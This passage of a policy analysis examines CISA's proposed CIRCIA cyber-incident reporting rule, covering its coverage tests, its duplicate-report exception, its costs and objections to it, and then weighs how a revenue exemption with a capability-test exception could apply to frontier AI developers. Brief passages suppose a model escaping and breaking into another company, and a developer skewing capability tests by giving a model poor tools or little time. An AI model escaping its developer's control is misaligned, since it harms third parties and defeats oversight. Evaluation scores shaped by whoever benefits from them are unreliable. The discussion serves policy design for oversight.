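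The details come from a proposed rule, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and later missed its own target of September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1 and that the review was still under way on November 11. CISA does not appear to have published the rule by early December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027.

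The 2024 proposal is the only public text, and the final rule may differ from it. The main deadlines, 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, are unlikely to change because Congress wrote them into the Act. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

### Who would have to report

The proposed rule covers an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector if it exceeds the federal small-business size standard or meets one of 16 criteria for particular kinds of organisation.

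The Small Business Administration sets a separate size standard for each industry. The limit is between 100 and 1,500 employees or between $2.5 million and $47 million in annual revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*. The law firm Pillsbury gives the example of a homebuilder with $40 million in revenue, which counts as small, and a soybean farm with $3 million, which does not.

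Many small organisations would still have to report. A hospital normally needs at least 100 beds to meet the health criterion, but a critical access hospital, a small and usually rural hospital with special Medicare status, meets it at any size. A community water system that serves more than 3,300 people meets the water criterion even if it has only a few employees.

These criteria roughly measure how much an organisation's failure would hurt the public. Other criteria rely on another agency's list. A company qualifies, for example, if the Pentagon's contract rules already require it to report cyber incidents, or if it is a bank under a federal regulator. This is also a form of deference, because CISA accepts another agency's decision about which organisations matter. It saves CISA work, but such a criterion stops covering anyone if the other agency's programme ends.

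CISA expects to cover 316,244 organisations and assumes that the vast majority are small businesses. Only about a tenth of the total are covered because of size alone. The size test mostly adds large companies that the other criteria miss, such as food producers and many oil and gas companies.

CISA considered dropping the size test, which it estimated would cut the number of covered organisations to about 285,000 and save industry up to $285 million over ten years. It acknowledged that size alone does not show how critical an organisation is, but kept the test because larger organisations suffer a disproportionate share of incidents, probably own more of the infrastructure, and tend to notice an intrusion sooner. The last reason concerns how useful the reports would be. It does not show that small organisations are safer, and an unnoticed intruder can do more damage.

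### One report instead of two

An organisation could skip reporting to CISA if it gave a "substantially similar" report to another federal agency. That report would have to be required by law, regulation or contract and contain information functionally equivalent to what CISA asks for, including the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the attacker's methods and the defences in place. The other agency would have to receive the report early enough to pass it to CISA by CISA's deadline.

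The two agencies also need a formal agreement and a way to share reports. CISA must post the agreement on its website and can end it at any time. The organisation is responsible for checking that an agreement covers both it and the incident.

Suppose a small defence contractor discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder has copied its designs. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the Pentagon's rules give contractors 72 hours to report, so the contractor has until 9 a.m. on Thursday. CISA's deadline is the same, so if the contractor reports at the last minute, the Pentagon has no time to forward the report to CISA. The agencies would probably need an automatic link between their systems, or the Pentagon would have to shorten its deadline.

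With an agreement, the contractor would report the incident only to the Pentagon. It would also have to tell the Pentagon if it later learned something important or paid a ransom, or tell CISA if the agreement didn't cover those reports. Without an agreement, it would have to report the incident to both agencies.

A bank would go through the same steps with its own regulator. If the regulator requires notice within 36 hours, that leaves plenty of time to forward the notice before the deadline. But if the notice is only a short email saying an incident has happened, it lacks the information CISA needs, and the bank must still send CISA a full report.

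The same conditions rule out some other reports that a company might already have to make.

| Existing or proposed report | Deadline | Could it replace CISA's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Public company's disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Four days | No, because it can arrive after CISA's deadline |
| Frontier developer's report to California | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No, because California is not a federal agency |
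| Frontier developer's report under the FRONTIER Act, if it passes | 72 hours | Only if the Commerce Department could forward it almost immediately and the contents matched |

CISA would still learn about every incident reported under this exception, whereas California's clause on federal incident rules does not require anyone to send the state a copy. The EU's AI Act gives model providers no similar credit for following general EU cyber law.

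### What the government expects it to cost

CISA estimated costs from 2023 to 2033, including its own preparations. It did not put a dollar value on the benefits.

| Item | CISA's main estimate |
|---|---|
| Organisations covered | 316,244 |
| Organisations in the same sectors left out | 12.9 million |
| Total cost | $2.6 billion |
| Cost to government | $1.2 billion |
| Cost to industry | $1.4 billion |
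| Exempt organisations finding out that they are exempt | $432 million |
| Covered organisations learning the rule and keeping up with it | $624 million |
| Keeping records after an incident | $306 million |
| Writing reports | $79 million |

The last four rows are parts of industry's $1.4 billion cost. The proposed rule covers only about 2.4% of organisations in these sectors, yet the exempt ones bear 30% of that cost. CISA assumes that each exempt organisation spends about 16 minutes of a manager's or lawyer's time, worth $34, checking whether the rule applies. The cost to exempt organisations is the least certain part of the estimate, since CISA cannot predict how many of them will read the rule.

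A covered organisation would spend about $3,200 on average over the whole period, mostly on reading the rule. CISA estimates that a first report takes three hours and a later update takes seven and a half. It expects about 5% of covered organisations to report an incident each year, although only 0.7% of defence contractors report under the Pentagon's existing rules. CISA's high estimate of the cost to industry is $3.2 billion, more than twice its main estimate.

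CISA believes that the exception for similar reports will save industry more than it costs the government, but it could not estimate the savings before negotiating any agreements. They will probably be modest, because by CISA's own figures all the reports together cost only $79 million to write. The exception can save no more than that in writing time, or about 5% of industry's total cost. But this estimate values an hour during an attack the same as any other hour, and a company with three engineers may find it very hard to spare three hours for paperwork while an intruder is still in its network.

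### Objections from both sides

Many companies that commented on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, require less of them and match other federal rules more closely. Members of Congress also objected to the proposal's breadth. Mondaq notes that CISA defines the sectors using older planning documents, many from 2015, that were not written to set the scope of a regulation. An organisation near the edge of a sector may therefore struggle to tell whether it has to report.

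The objection to duplication is stronger, because the federal government already had more than three dozen requirements to report cyber incidents when CISA wrote its proposal, and CIRCIA does not cancel any of them. The exception for equivalent reports helps only when CISA has signed an agreement with the other agency. An agreement with the Pentagon would be especially useful, because about 72,000 of the covered organisations are defence contractors. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

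Other critics worried early on that the rule would exempt smaller organisations despite their importance to critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Cooley. CISA estimates that most covered organisations are small, which addresses much of this concern. Some gaps remain. For example, a small supplier that meets none of the criteria would not have to report, but a covered customer would if an attacker used that supplier to break into the customer's network.

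One sentence in Cooley's summary joined the size test and the sector criteria with "and", but the proposed rule joins them with "or". With "and", the rule would exempt every small hospital and water system. If a specialist law firm can misstate the test, many of the 12.9 million exempt organisations may need more than 16 minutes to understand it.

### How CIRCIA could apply to AI developers

CISA's proposal has no criterion for frontier models, but its information technology criterion could cover some of their developers. That criterion covers companies of any size that knowingly provide software or computing services to the federal government. It also covers companies that sell software designed to run with special privileges on a computer, which could include some AI agents.

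Laboratory A from the earlier example earns about $7 million a year, so it would be small if its industry had a limit near the top of the $2.5 million to $47 million range. It might then not have to report incidents to CISA unless it sold to the government or met another criterion. Laboratory B earns $600 million, which exceeds every dollar limit. Either result could change if their industry's limit is based on headcount instead of revenue.

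For a covered developer, a theft of model weights would probably count as a "substantial loss of confidentiality". The developer would have to report it within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt. California would not require a report in that case. The developer would also have to describe its defences and how the thief got past them, so the government would learn something about security at a small laboratory, but only after the theft.

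The rule is less suited to incidents in which a model escapes, because it requires a covered company to report incidents that the company itself experiences. If a developer's model broke into another company, the victim might have to report the attack while the developer would not have to, unless the escape had also compromised the developer's own systems.

### A size exemption with a capability exception

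An AI law could use the same structure as CISA's coverage test. It could exempt developers with $500 million or less in revenue from the duty to secure model weights, unless one of their models reached a defined level of dangerous ability in tests. Such a law would exempt most small developers but cover one whose model could, for example, break into a defended computer network.

The tests would be much harder to apply than CISA's criteria. A water company knows how many people it serves, but a developer may not know what its model can do until someone has spent weeks testing it. Mistakes would also cost more, and a developer would have far more reason to dispute or manipulate the result, because the hypothetical security programme used earlier costs $10 million a year, while being covered by CISA's proposal costs a small organisation about $3,200 over a decade.

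The drafters would first have to decide which exemptions the test overrides. An exception to the revenue threshold alone would not cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is far below the state laws' compute threshold. If the test overrode both thresholds, the state would need another way to choose which of the many smaller models to test. One option is to test models above 10^25 operations and any smaller model that does unusually well on public benchmarks.

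They would also have to define what level of ability is dangerous. A fixed level, such as completing a particular simulated attack, is easy to understand, but open models will eventually reach it. The law could then end the security duty, provided it compared models on each dangerous ability separately. The EU's code of practice already ends its security duty for a model when a better open model exists.

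Capability tests miss the training period. A law could cover it by requiring basic protection once a training run passes the lower compute threshold, and lifting the requirement if the model does poorly in tests. A developer whose model did poorly would pay for a few months of security instead of a permanent programme. It would also need to test the model again after substantial fine-tuning or after giving it powerful new tools.

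The choice of tester affects both the cost and how far anyone can trust the result.

| Who tests the exempt developer's model | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model and need not give anyone else access | Saves money if the model scores badly, and can arrange this by giving it poor tools or too little time |
| A private testing company | Has specialist staff and can serve many developers | May go easy on a developer that chooses and pays it, and is one more company that could leak the model |
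| A government institute | Has no financial interest in the score and can compare many models | Needs more staff, and legal power to demand access |

A government institute seems the best choice to check the results that decide whether a developer is exempt. The developer could run a standard set of tests first, and the institute could repeat them for models near the dangerous level and for a random sample of the rest. Its staff could work on the developer's computers, so that no copy of the weights had to leave the building.

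At the prices in AISI's experiments, the computing for 100 attempts at a simulated network attack would cost at most about $8,500. Skilled staff cost much more, and tests of biological skills may require laboratory work. If a complete assessment cost $200,000, testing 20 small developers a year would cost $4 million, more than a quarter of CAISI's $15 million appropriation.

The tests would also make mistakes. Suppose 40 small developers each have one model above the lower compute threshold, and four of those models are dangerous. If the tests detect 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they would catch 3.6 dangerous models and flag 1.8 harmless ones on average. About a third of the developers that had to pay for security would not have needed it, so flagged developers should be able to ask for a second test. But a plain size exemption would miss all four dangerous models,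 and a law without any exemption would burden all 36 developers of harmless ones.

The state cannot enforce a reporting rule against a developer it does not know exists. CISA acknowledges a similar problem with its own rule, because it can pursue an organisation for failing to report an incident only if it learns of the incident some other way. The rule covers more than 300,000 organisations, and CISA expects to send them about 100 requests for information and five subpoenas a year. An AI law would need to make small developers register when they begin a large training run, which the FRONTIER Act requires only of large developers.

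The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no capability exception of this kind. The European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 operations is similar, as is the equal-performance clause that California's legislature deleted from SB 1047, but both are exceptions to compute thresholds, not to size exemptions. Anthropic has suggested a future capability threshold for a law's coverage in general, but does not specify who would test a developer that is currently exempt.
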